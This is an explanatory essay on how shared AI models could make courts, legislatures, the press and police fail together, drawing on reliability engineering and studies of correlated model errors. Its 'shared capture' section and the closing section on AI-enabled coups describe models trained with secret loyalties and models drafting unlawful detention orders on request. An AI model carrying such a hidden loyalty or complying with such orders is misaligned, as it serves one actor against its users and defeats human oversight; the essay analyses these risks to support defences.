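# Keeping courts, legislatures, the press and security forces independent when all of them use AI

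## Why courts, legislatures, the press and security forces used to fail separately

Checks on power are the institutions that can stop, expose or refuse to take part in an abuse by whoever governs. Courts strike down unlawful orders, legislatures question ministers and withhold money, newspapers publish what officials would rather hide, and soldiers and police can refuse illegal commands. A country keeps several checks because any one may fail, and the arrangement works as long as they do not all fail over the same matter at the same time. This is now less certain because all four have begun to use large language models, programs that answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language, and only a few companies make the leading ones.

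Suppose an interior minister uses an old emergency law to hold forty strike leaders for a month without charge. Parliament had suspended the law's requirement that a judge approve detentions within two days, but a little-known court ruling later restored it. A judge considering the prisoners' application for release asks an AI model whether the two-day rule still applies. A legislative aide asks the same model to summarise the minister's powers for a committee. An editor asks it whether the detentions break any law, and a police captain asks whether his order to keep the cells locked is lawful. The later ruling is missing from the model's training material, so all four get the same wrong answer. The judge turns down the application, the aide leaves the rule out of the briefing, the editor runs a short item on page nine and the captain keeps the cells locked. Nobody has bribed or threatened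 anyone. If the captain has doubts and calls the aide, the aide will repeat the same answer and the captain will take it as confirmation.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) makes the same point about groups of AI programs, which may look independent while sharing models, training data and errors. Their agreement then proves little. It wouldn't help much if the captain told the model to check its own answer, either. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) explains that a model's criticism of itself comes from the same training and the same probabilities that produced the error.

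Parts of this scene are already common. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 answered. More than 60% of those had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most often for legal research, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The low response rate makes these figures rough. The judges also preferred research tools built for lawyers to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. That makes the scene only slightly less likely, because a legal product may run on a general model from one of the large companies, and its name may not tell the judge which one.

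A top US Senate administrator issued a memo in March 2026 clearing aides to use Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for official work, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. The memo, reproduced in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, lists briefing material and research among the uses for Copilot. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude was used in the US raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and in targeting against Iran.

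### Five checks and one shared cause

The scene shows a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail together. The institutions lacked decorrelation, the property that one institution's failure does not make another's more likely.

The idea comes from engineering, and it matters particularly in nuclear engineering. A reactor has spare pumps and generators, which help little if one fault stops them all. A guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), defines these events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes" and notes that most reactor risk studies of its time found that such failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage. Components can fail together because they have the same maker, a similar design, a shared location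 or a common maintenance routine. The guide treats fully different components as safe from the problem, but warns about different components that contain identical parts. Two institutions that buy different AI products built on the same model are in that position.

*On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, observes that such failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that rely on spares, and that the term still has no standard definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a useful distinction between common-mode failure and propagation, in which trouble in one service helps to bring down another. If the editor had dropped the story because the court had already ruled the detentions legal, the court's failure would have spread to the newspaper. But in the scene, the editor never heard of the ruling. An editor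 can guard against propagation by doubting the court, but that does nothing about an error in the editor's own tool.

A small calculation gives an idea of the stakes. Suppose a country has five checks, and each misses a given abuse with probability 0.1. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that one shared cause disables all five at once, 1 time in 100, while each check's overall miss rate stays at 0.1. Each check must then do slightly better when the shared cause is absent. Calling that lower rate r,

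0.01 + 0.99 × r = 0.1, so r = 1/11, or about 0.091.

The chance that all five miss the abuse becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)⁵ ≈ 0.010006,

or about 1 in 100. That is a thousand times as often as before, and no single check has become any worse.

An inspector who examined the five institutions one at a time would notice no change, since each still misses one abuse in ten. Comparing them in pairs would barely help. When the court has missed an abuse, the newspaper's chance of missing it too has risen from 10% to about 18%, which is easy to overlook in a short run of cases. The damage is concentrated in the rare cases where all five fail. Once four institutions have missed an abuse, the fifth misses it about 99% of the time, compared with 10% if it were independent.

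Adding more checks that share the same cause of failure barely helps. Ten independent checks would all miss an abuse 1 time in 10 billion, but ten that share the cause would still all miss it about 1 time in 100. Moving one check out of the shared cause's reach helps more. If four of the five remain exposed and the fifth fails independently, all five miss an abuse only about 1 time in 1,000.

Nobody knows the true miss rates of courts or newspapers, and a real shared cause would seldom disable every institution completely. Still, the example is not extreme. In it, one tenth of each institution's failures come from a shared cause. Engineers call this share the beta factor, and the IAEA guide suggests one tenth as a presumably cautious assumption for a first screening of reactor parts.

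### What kept human institutions apart

No one designed most of the safeguards that made human institutions fail separately. They arose because institutions consist of many people with different employers, educations, neighbours and consciences. Ten of these safeguards matter most here. Some protect mainly against mistakes, and others against deliberate pressure on the institution.

| Source of independence | How it worked | Guards mainly against |
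|---|---|---|
| Rival owners and competition for scoops | A newspaper gains by printing what its competitor got wrong or held back. | Mistakes and pressure |
| Professional ethics | Judges, reporters and officers answer to codes that the government of the day did not write. Those codes also demand checking, such as a second source. | Mistakes and pressure |
| Separate recruitment and training | Law schools, newsrooms and military academies choose different people and teach them different habits, so their blind spots fall in different places. | Mistakes |
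| Juries drawn by lot | Nobody can choose or bribe jurors long before the draw, and the draw mixes people of different experience. | Mistakes and pressure |
| Local loyalties | A mayor or a regional police chief lives among the people whom an order from the capital would hurt. | Pressure |
| Insiders who leak | A clerk who sees an abuse can pass the papers to a reporter or an opposition member. | Pressure |
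| Rulers' need for many people's cooperation | A large abuse takes thousands of clerks, drivers, guards and taxpayers, and any of them can work slowly or stop. | Pressure |
| Rival security forces | Army, police and intelligence services have separate commanders, and a plotter has to win over or outmanoeuvre them all. | Pressure |
| Overlapping social ties | The judge's brother belongs to the union and the captain's neighbour works at the newspaper, so no institution becomes a closed camp. | Pressure |
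| Individual conscience | Some people will not do certain things, whatever the order says. | Pressure |

Differences between people are enough by themselves to protect against mistakes. People who learned their trade in different places tend to make different mistakes, so one catches what another misses. People with the same training are more likely to miss the same things. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which applies this reasoning to software security, describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The paper attributes this to people with the same training making similar mistakes in the same hard places.

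Differences in schooling do not protect institutions from pressure, because whoever applies it can adapt to each institution in turn. A minister can threaten a judge on Monday and an editor on Tuesday. He fails when some of these people have obligations to someone else, or when he needs more of them than he can frighten. Forethought observes that takeovers also typically need secrecy, because too many people would oppose them if they were exposed, and each additional person who must know might leak the plan. It also counts the friction of a large bureaucracy as a limit on rulers, along with soldiers and officials who refuse or delay unlawful orders, as several South Korean commanders did in 2024.

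Two of these protections depend on acts that other people can see. When a newspaper prints something false, its competitors can correct it in front of the same readers. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) contrasts this with conversations between a person and an AI model, which are private, so rivals have nothing to correct. A court can also summon an official and cross-examine her, and she has a reputation to lose, which a model does not. The draft notes that there is not yet a reliable way to confirm that the reasoning a model displays is the reasoning that produced its answer.

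Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors, put more weight on everyday dealings between colleagues. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) they argue that institutions stay healthy because people inside them take intellectual risks and challenge the status quo, and that AI systems erode this. They conclude that current AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions", a much stronger claim than is needed to worry that the four institutions will fail together. That worry is justified because people in all four now ask the same program, when they would once have asked different colleagues.

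### Why the sources lasted, and what could remove them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that institutions have stayed responsive to people largely because they needed people. Voting and consumer choice visibly contribute to this, but the paper gives more weight to the state's dependence on its citizens. A state needs them to pay taxes, run the economy, staff its offices and serve in its army, and even a totalitarian state needs people in its security services. These people keep some discretion. Officials apply rules with judgment, soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that harms the families of its own police risks losing their cooperation.

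The best evidence offered for this is that states that live off oil revenue, and so need little tax from their citizens, tend to be less answerable to them. If AI systems came to do most of the work and produce most of the revenue, every state could gradually become less answerable in the same way, and a security service made up largely of machines would have few people in it who could refuse orders. Most of the pressures listed in the table depend on this need for people's work and taxes.

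Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that institutions will correct one another as they have before. First, institutions can influence one another for the worse as easily as for the better. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades bending both state policy and public attitudes. Second, relying on one institution to fix another can overload the first. If the state distributes the wealth that AI produces, for example, citizens are safer from the market but more dependent on the state. Third, every institution faces similar incentives to replace people with AI, because AI is cheaper or faster or because a rival has already adopted it. These shared incentives can lead to a slow common-mode failure that nobody has to plan.

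The tobacco case also shows that these institutions' failures were never fully independent. Judges, ministers and editors have often come from the same few schools, and local loyalty has shielded local abuses as well as resisting national ones. But according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, when power became concentrated in one domain, others often remained open as a counterweight, so that popular mobilisation could push back after the rich had captured a government. They think AI is different because it can weaken citizens' leverage over the economy, public opinion, politics and the armed forces all at once. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) finds a similar pattern in its analysis of authority, which uses six tests that normally work as largely separate checks. Three of them depend on the unstated condition that the two sides have a roughly equal understanding,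 and all three weaken together when that condition no longer holds.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum reply to the 2025 paper, praises it but argues that its scenarios still depend on AI systems that pursue ends people did not intend, and rates them as much less worrying than AI that seeks power outright. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Both criticisms weaken the case that humans will permanently lose influence, but they have less force against the narrower problem of institutions losing their independence. If a court and a police force both replace their legal advisers with the same model, they lose a source of independence that same year, even if the technology never improves again.

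### Three ways of failing together

The detention scene shows a shared mistake, in which several AI systems get the same thing wrong without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the general mechanism. A small number of models now underlie applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can affect everything built on it.

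The same scene could also result from shared capture, in which one actor bends several institutions' AI systems to its purpose. Suppose the ruling was in the training material after all, but someone with access to the model, perhaps an employee of the company or an official who pressured the company, had trained it to interpret emergency powers broadly whenever this minister was involved. Researchers call such a hidden disposition to serve a particular actor a secret loyalty. The four answers would look the same, but the minister would have gained something that used to require approaching a judge, an aide, an editor and a captain separately, each of whom might have refused or told someone.

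In a shared outage, several institutions lose their AI systems at once. An accident, an attack or a company's decision to cut off its customers takes the service down on the night of the arrests, and the court, the committee and the newsroom no longer have the staff to work without it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through the interfaces that connect them to other software. The figure covers companies and not courts or parliaments, but public bodies that buy from the same market face the same concentration. People can see an outage and start to improvise, whereas a mistaken or captured system keeps producing answers that look normal.

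### How a model is made, and where each measure acts

Four measures could help prevent these failures: buying AI models from different vendors, writing separate behaviour specifications, letting each institution fine-tune and control its own model, and keeping humans who can refuse. These measures act at different points, so it helps to know roughly how a company makes a language model.

In pretraining, the first stage, the company runs an enormous amount of text through a program and adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, as do most of its gaps, such as the missing court ruling. The company makes its specialised versions from the resulting base model. In post-training, the company trains the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's own answers, to make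 it helpful and to set what it refuses. Many companies guide this with a behaviour specification, a document describing how the model should behave, which some call a constitution. Finally, the company or the customer places instructions in front of every conversation. A customer can also pay for fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the customer chooses.

Buying from different vendors has the widest reach of the technical measures because it changes every one of these stages. It is also the simplest protection against a shared outage, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want procurement rules that let public bodies switch suppliers without rebuilding their systems. Its value against shared mistakes depends on how different the vendors' models are, and they may not differ much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from different organisations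 were highly correlated.

Separate behaviour specifications change a model's post-training and instructions. They could require a court's model to set out the case against the government before the case for it, and a police model to flag any detention that needs a judge's approval. But two models with different specifications and the same base model would both still lack a ruling missing from the base model's training data, unless their instructions also made them look up the current law. Who writes the specifications matters as much as how many there are, since a minister who drafted all four would have control over all four institutions' models.

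An institution that fine-tunes and controls its own model gains a say over post-training. If it also runs the model on its own machines, the vendor can no longer suddenly change or withdraw it. These steps protect against outages and some kinds of capture, but they do not undo anything that happened to the base model before the institution received it, whether a gap in the training text or a secret loyalty. Fine-tuning also does not make a court independent if a ministry does it for the court.

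One of the four measures is to keep humans who can refuse after the model has answered. The weaker form is sign-off, in which a named person must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would require sign-off, with a route of appeal, wherever a court's AI goes beyond internal memos and starts to recommend sentences or bail. A stronger form is the veto holder, a person whose refusal stops or delays the action. Human refusal is the closest of the four measures to the old human sources of independence, and the only one that can work when every model has failed. But a veto holder may still rely on the model, as the police captain in the scene did when he used it to decide whether to open the cells.

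## Whether separately built systems make separate mistakes

Buying AI models from different vendors protects institutions against a shared mistake only if the vendors' models get different things wrong. Software engineers studied a similar question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams work separately to write the same program from the same instructions, and another program runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If one version in three has a fault, the other two outvote it. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, dates the idea to 1978 and says people have started to experiment with it again because language models now write extra versions cheaply.

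The idea was appealing because of the same multiplication as in the example of the five checks. In the detention scene, the court, the committee, the newspaper and the police could each use a different company's model, but the multiplication would apply only if those models' mistakes were independent.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs make separate mistakes. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write 27 versions of the software for a simple anti-missile system, which reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and corrected ambiguities in the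 written requirements that an earlier research team had run into, so unclear instructions were unlikely to cause the same error in several programs.

Nine programs came from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Each had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

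Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average program failed on 7 tests in 10,000. If failures at these rates had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests, and three or more would probably never have done so. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 tests and three or more on 704. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

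Copying does not explain the shared faults, which turned up in programs from both universities, 3,000 miles apart. Some of them look like gaps in school geometry. The software had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds. The students gave very similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

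Even so, voting among separately developed programs helped. The average program failed on 0.07% of tests, while the average vote among three programs failed on 0.004%, about one-seventeenth as often. If the programs had failed independently, a vote among three would have failed on only about one test in a million. The actual failure rate was more than thirty times the rate calculated by multiplication.

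### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who championed N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment in a series of papers. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, almost five years after the first results.

Much of the criticism was that the programmers were students doing a class project, and that a disciplined process with better testing would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also suspected that UCLA's stricter process made programs more alike. Its latest specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams little to do differently. The best evidence on this point came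 from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA produced 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics pointed out that in their own latest experiment, only one identical pair was found among the 82 faults they removed before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered that this was the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Many joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the code. The same can happen in institutions. A court's model might get the two-day rule wrong because it lacks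 the later ruling, and a police model might get it wrong because it misreads the emergency law, but both errors would keep the prisoners in their cells.

Mark Joseph, another of the critics, made an objection that deserves more credit than Knight and Leveson gave it. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when several versions produce the same wrong answer. If they are wrong in different ways, the disagreement is visible and nobody acts on their answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when someone needs one has also failed. Who is right depends on whether there is something safe to do when the versions disagree. Swedish railway engineers ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. A court has a similar safe default if the law says that a prisoner goes free unless the government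 proves its case. A newspaper whose two models disagree about a story an hour before printing can drop the story, but that is a weaker safeguard because a minister may want it dropped.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that the programs did not fail independently on the problem they had set, and they used students, most of whom had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Programs written by professionals might not have failed any more independently. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student who had none.

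### Why hard questions defeat separate builders

Eckhardt and Lee had already offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for some task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, so that θ is close to 0 for an easy input and high for a treacherous one. Now pick two of the programs at random. On any one input they fail independently, so the chance that both fail on it is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

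P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ,

where p is the average failure rate. The last step is just the usual formula for a variance. Since a variance is never negative, two separately built programs fail together at least as often as p², and they match p² only if every input is equally hard. Keeping the teams apart does nothing to change this.

Suppose nine legal questions in ten are easy and AI systems get 5% of them wrong, while the tenth is hard and they get 55% of those wrong. Overall each system is wrong on

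0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1,

or one question in ten. Two systems are both wrong on

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325,

which is more than three times the 0.01 that independence would give. Nobody in this example copied anything or trained on the same text. Some questions are simply harder than others.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). They supposed that the two programs come from different methods, A and B, each with its own hard inputs. The formula becomes

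P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is high when the same inputs are hard for both methods, and it can be negative when one method does well on inputs that are hard for the other. As in the example above, each system in the table is wrong on 10% of all questions, and a tenth of the questions are hard for it. Only the overlap between the two sets of hard questions changes.

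| Second system | Hard questions in common | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same method as the first | All | 3.25% |
| Different method | Half | 2% |
| Different method | None | 0.75% |

The last row is better than the 1% that independence would give. This is possible in principle, but it requires methods with opposite weaknesses.

In the detention scene, a second method might be to search the courts' own register of rulings. The search would find the later ruling missing from the model's training text, though it might miss another that a clerk filed under the wrong law. Two models that both answer from memory look more like the first row of the table, even if two companies made them, but finding out how much more would require testing actual models.

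### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a test of their own. On one leaderboard, Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce the same answer a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, most questions had ten options, and the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

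Random choice is a weak baseline, because most models will tend to pick a wrong option that sounds right, and most people probably would too. But whatever the reason, a judge and a police captain who consulted two of these models would often have received the same wrong answer.

The choice of company made surprisingly little difference. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs did. Accuracy mattered more. Agreement was about 5.5 points higher when one model of a pair was one standard deviation more accurate, and it rose further when both were more accurate. This is a problem for the vendor measure, because a court and a police force that each buy the best model from a different company have chosen the kind of pair that agrees most on its errors, although those models also make fewer errors.

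Systems bought from different companies may also be less independent than they seem. On Helm, a Google model and a model from a company called Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

They also simulated a job market. Up to 20 firms offered the same job, each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, and each interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any careful recruiter would have turned down, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. Still, the experiment resembles the situation of a prisoner's family that tries the court, then a member of parliament,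 then a newspaper, and gets the same answer from each.

Using one company's model to check another's is a weaker safeguard than it looks, for the same reason. When Kim and colleagues let one model mark the answers of others, it gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given that answer too. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a more careful check on 300 real claims, giving several open models the same evidence for each. Some models proposed findings backed by quotations, and another model, the auditor, judged whether each quotation settled the claim. Verdicts that survived the audit were right 77% to 81% of the time. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the verdicts more accurate, or make their errors more independent of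 those of a single model judging the claims alone. These were fairly small models, and the largest commercial ones might behave differently.

### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures a group of models by its effective number of votes, which is the number of fully independent judges that would be as informative as the group.

Kohli gave nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's, 1,000 pairs of sentences and had them decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct. Kohli then calculated the correlation between the errors of every two models, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The average over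 all 36 pairs of models was 0.391.

The step from there to votes uses a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish devised for surveys, where interviewing ten people from one street gives less information than interviewing ten from all over the country. Suppose k judges are equally reliable and every two of them have an error correlation of φ. When one averages their errors, the variance of the average is the variance for a single judge multiplied by

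(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

For n independent judges the multiplier would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391 this is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18.

Adding more models of the same kind hardly changes the result. Five are worth 1.95 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

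The formula describes averages, but the danger for checks on power is that all of them fail at once. Here the formula's result happens to agree fairly well with how often all the models failed together. The average model was wrong on about 32% of the items. Two independent judges with that error rate would both be wrong on about 10.5% of items, and three would all be wrong on about 3.4%. All nine models were wrong together on 5.1%, which is between those two figures. Nine independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in a thousand. Agreement was also poor evidence of truth, since the answer was wrong 9.1% of the time when all nine models gave the same one.

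Kohli's results confirm that it matters little whether two models come from the same company: their errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 if they did and 0.39 if they didn't. The three most closely correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes was 1.93, lower than for an average group of seven. Kohli's explanation is that the best models concentrate their errors on the same hard items, which fits the pattern Kim and colleagues found. Rewording the instructions changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

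For comparison, Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on which of three sets of sentences they judged. Kohli simulated the panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the spread of labels that the hundred people had given. Like Eckhardt and Lee's model, this method accounts for some items being harder than others, but it misses any further similarity between particular people. Ten judges who went to the same law school would therefore probably be worth fewer votes than Kohli estimated. People do seem to err more independently than the models did, but the size of the advantage is uncertain, and it is smallest in professions where everyone has had the same training.

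Some of the models' shared errors are defensible minority readings. About 70% of the items that all nine models got wrong were among those on which people disagreed most, and on average a third of the people had given the models' answer. But when Kohli kept only the items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting study cited earlier, Theodor Spiro reports a much higher correlation. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes had since become known, and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. He gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical figure for human forecasters. By Kish's formula, a correlation of 0.77 means the three models would count as about 1.2 independent votes.

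The 0.77 is probably too high a measure of what the models share. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never met, because both would be off by −0.5 whenever an event happened and by +0.5 whenever it did not. Real forecasts are better than that, but the shared outcome still pushes the correlation up. The human figure comes from another study, so it may not be inflated in the same way. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and this finding is less affected by the problem.

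### Pairs that differ more than others

Some models make more independent mistakes than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which ones from how they write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor. If compressing two texts together saves much more space than compressing them separately, the texts share patterns. Two texts with a similar mix of characters would also compress well together, so the researchers repeated the comparison on scrambled text and subtracted that effect. Then they measured how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

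They scored shared failure on a scale where 0 is the level they would expect by chance. The pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167, and the pairs with the least similar writing scored about half that, 0.086. Similarity in what the answers meant did not distinguish pairs that shared more failures from pairs that shared fewer. The link between writing and shared failure was weak, with a correlation of −0.216. It had the same sign on all ten tests, but was clear enough to rule out zero on only four.

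Even the least similar pairs of models shared failures more often than chance predicts. Tieman and Markou based the chance level on how often all the other models gave particular wrong answers, so a mistake that nearly every model makes counts partly as chance. This makes sense for comparing pairs, but it sets aside some of the mistakes that would worry a country most, those that every available model makes.

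The choice of pair can also matter a lot in Kohli's figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16, which makes them worth 1.7 votes together, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were worth 1.25. A government could therefore get more independence by testing models on its own legal questions and buying a pair with few joint errors than by just requiring two suppliers. This is politically difficult because each institution left to itself will probably buy the most accurate model it can afford, while anyone who picks the combination for all of them has influence over the court's, the legislature's and the police's purchases at once.

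*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) offers the most optimistic reading of the evidence. It tested five leading models on 500 everyday calculations in subjects such as finance, health and physics, and scored their answers against calculators from Omni Calculator, which employs four of the seven authors. The models got between 45% and 63% right, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. Herambourg and colleagues conclude that the models complement one another and that combining them could make a system more robust.

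These correlations are at least as high as Kohli's. Five models with correlations in this range would be worth between 1.4 and 2.0 independent votes. The two studies describe about the same degree of overlap, though one calls it partial independence and the other a severe deficit.

Herambourg and colleagues are right, though, that two models can fail on the same question and still give different answers, which the correlations hide. One question was how much $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. The correct answer was $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5 gave $53,908.65, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave $53,906.50 and DeepSeek V3.2 gave $53,890.45. Anyone who compared the three would have known that at least two were wrong, and could have used a calculator. Comparing models works much less well for the detention question, because it has only two possible answers, so two models that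 both get it wrong necessarily agree.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a comparison of 50 models on six prediction tasks, found that the models resemble one another but rarely all reject the same person, leaving them no recourse. Even rewording the instructions to a single model produced some variety in its predictions. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. This is probably in part because each firm turned away three-quarters of applicants, which makes rejection by every firm much more common than in a task where most people pass.

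Even if shared mistakes are rare, that is less reassuring for checks on power than for job applicants. The calculation with five checks showed that even a rare shared cause can do a lot of damage. If a country has ten abuses of power in a decade, even a few that every institution's model misses could do serious harm.

Rare events are also the hardest to test for. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. To be 95% confident that two systems fail together in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases, a tester needs about 300,000 test cases without a joint failure, and nobody has that many realistic cases of contested emergency detention. Tests can show that two models share many errors, as these do, but they cannot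 show that two models will never make the same critical error.

### Wrong answers and improper orders

All the experiments with language models described here use tasks with a reference answer and count how often the models get it wrong. Few of those tasks resemble legal work. The leaderboard questions are mostly like school and university exam questions, and the models answered Kohli's and Spiro's questions without looking anything up. A court's AI system that searches current rulings before answering may make different errors. If two courts use the same search service, both may also miss whatever it leaves out, even if their models come from different companies.

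A larger omission is that tests of wrong answers don't measure whether a model follows improper orders. Suppose the interior minister's office tells the police force's model to draft papers extending the detentions without a judge's signature. The model may be able to state the two-day rule correctly and still draft the papers. No such test would count this as a failure, because the papers could be accurate in every detail even though nobody should have written them.

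Models might be expected to differ more here than on exam questions. Companies pretrain their models on much of the same public text, but each decides in post-training what its model should refuse, and their models may also settle conflicts between values differently. There is equally good reason to expect the opposite, because every vendor wants a model that follows its customers' instructions, and a government department is a customer. A correlation of 0.391 on sentence pairs does not help decide between the two. To find out, someone would have to give several companies' models the same series of improper orders, worded as an official would word them, and count how often all of them complied.

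The case for separate vendors is stronger when the concern is deliberate tampering. If someone at one company trains a secret loyalty into its model, other companies' models do not acquire it just because they make similar mistakes about interest rates or court rulings. The plotter would have to infiltrate each company separately.

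## The United States government and its several AI suppliers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends that governments get AI for critical systems, including military ones, from several independent providers to protect against coups. The US government already buys from several companies, and in 2026 it tried to drive one of them out of federal business. The dispute is a good test of how well using several vendors protects against shared capture and shared outage.

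### Why a government might want several providers

The report is about AI systems much more capable than those of 2025, which could do the work of soldiers, officials and AI researchers. Such systems could help a small group seize power in three ways. An army of AI-controlled robots might have a singular loyalty, openly obeying one leader whatever he orders. A model might have a secret loyalty to someone other than its buyer. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest systems and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into other people's computers.

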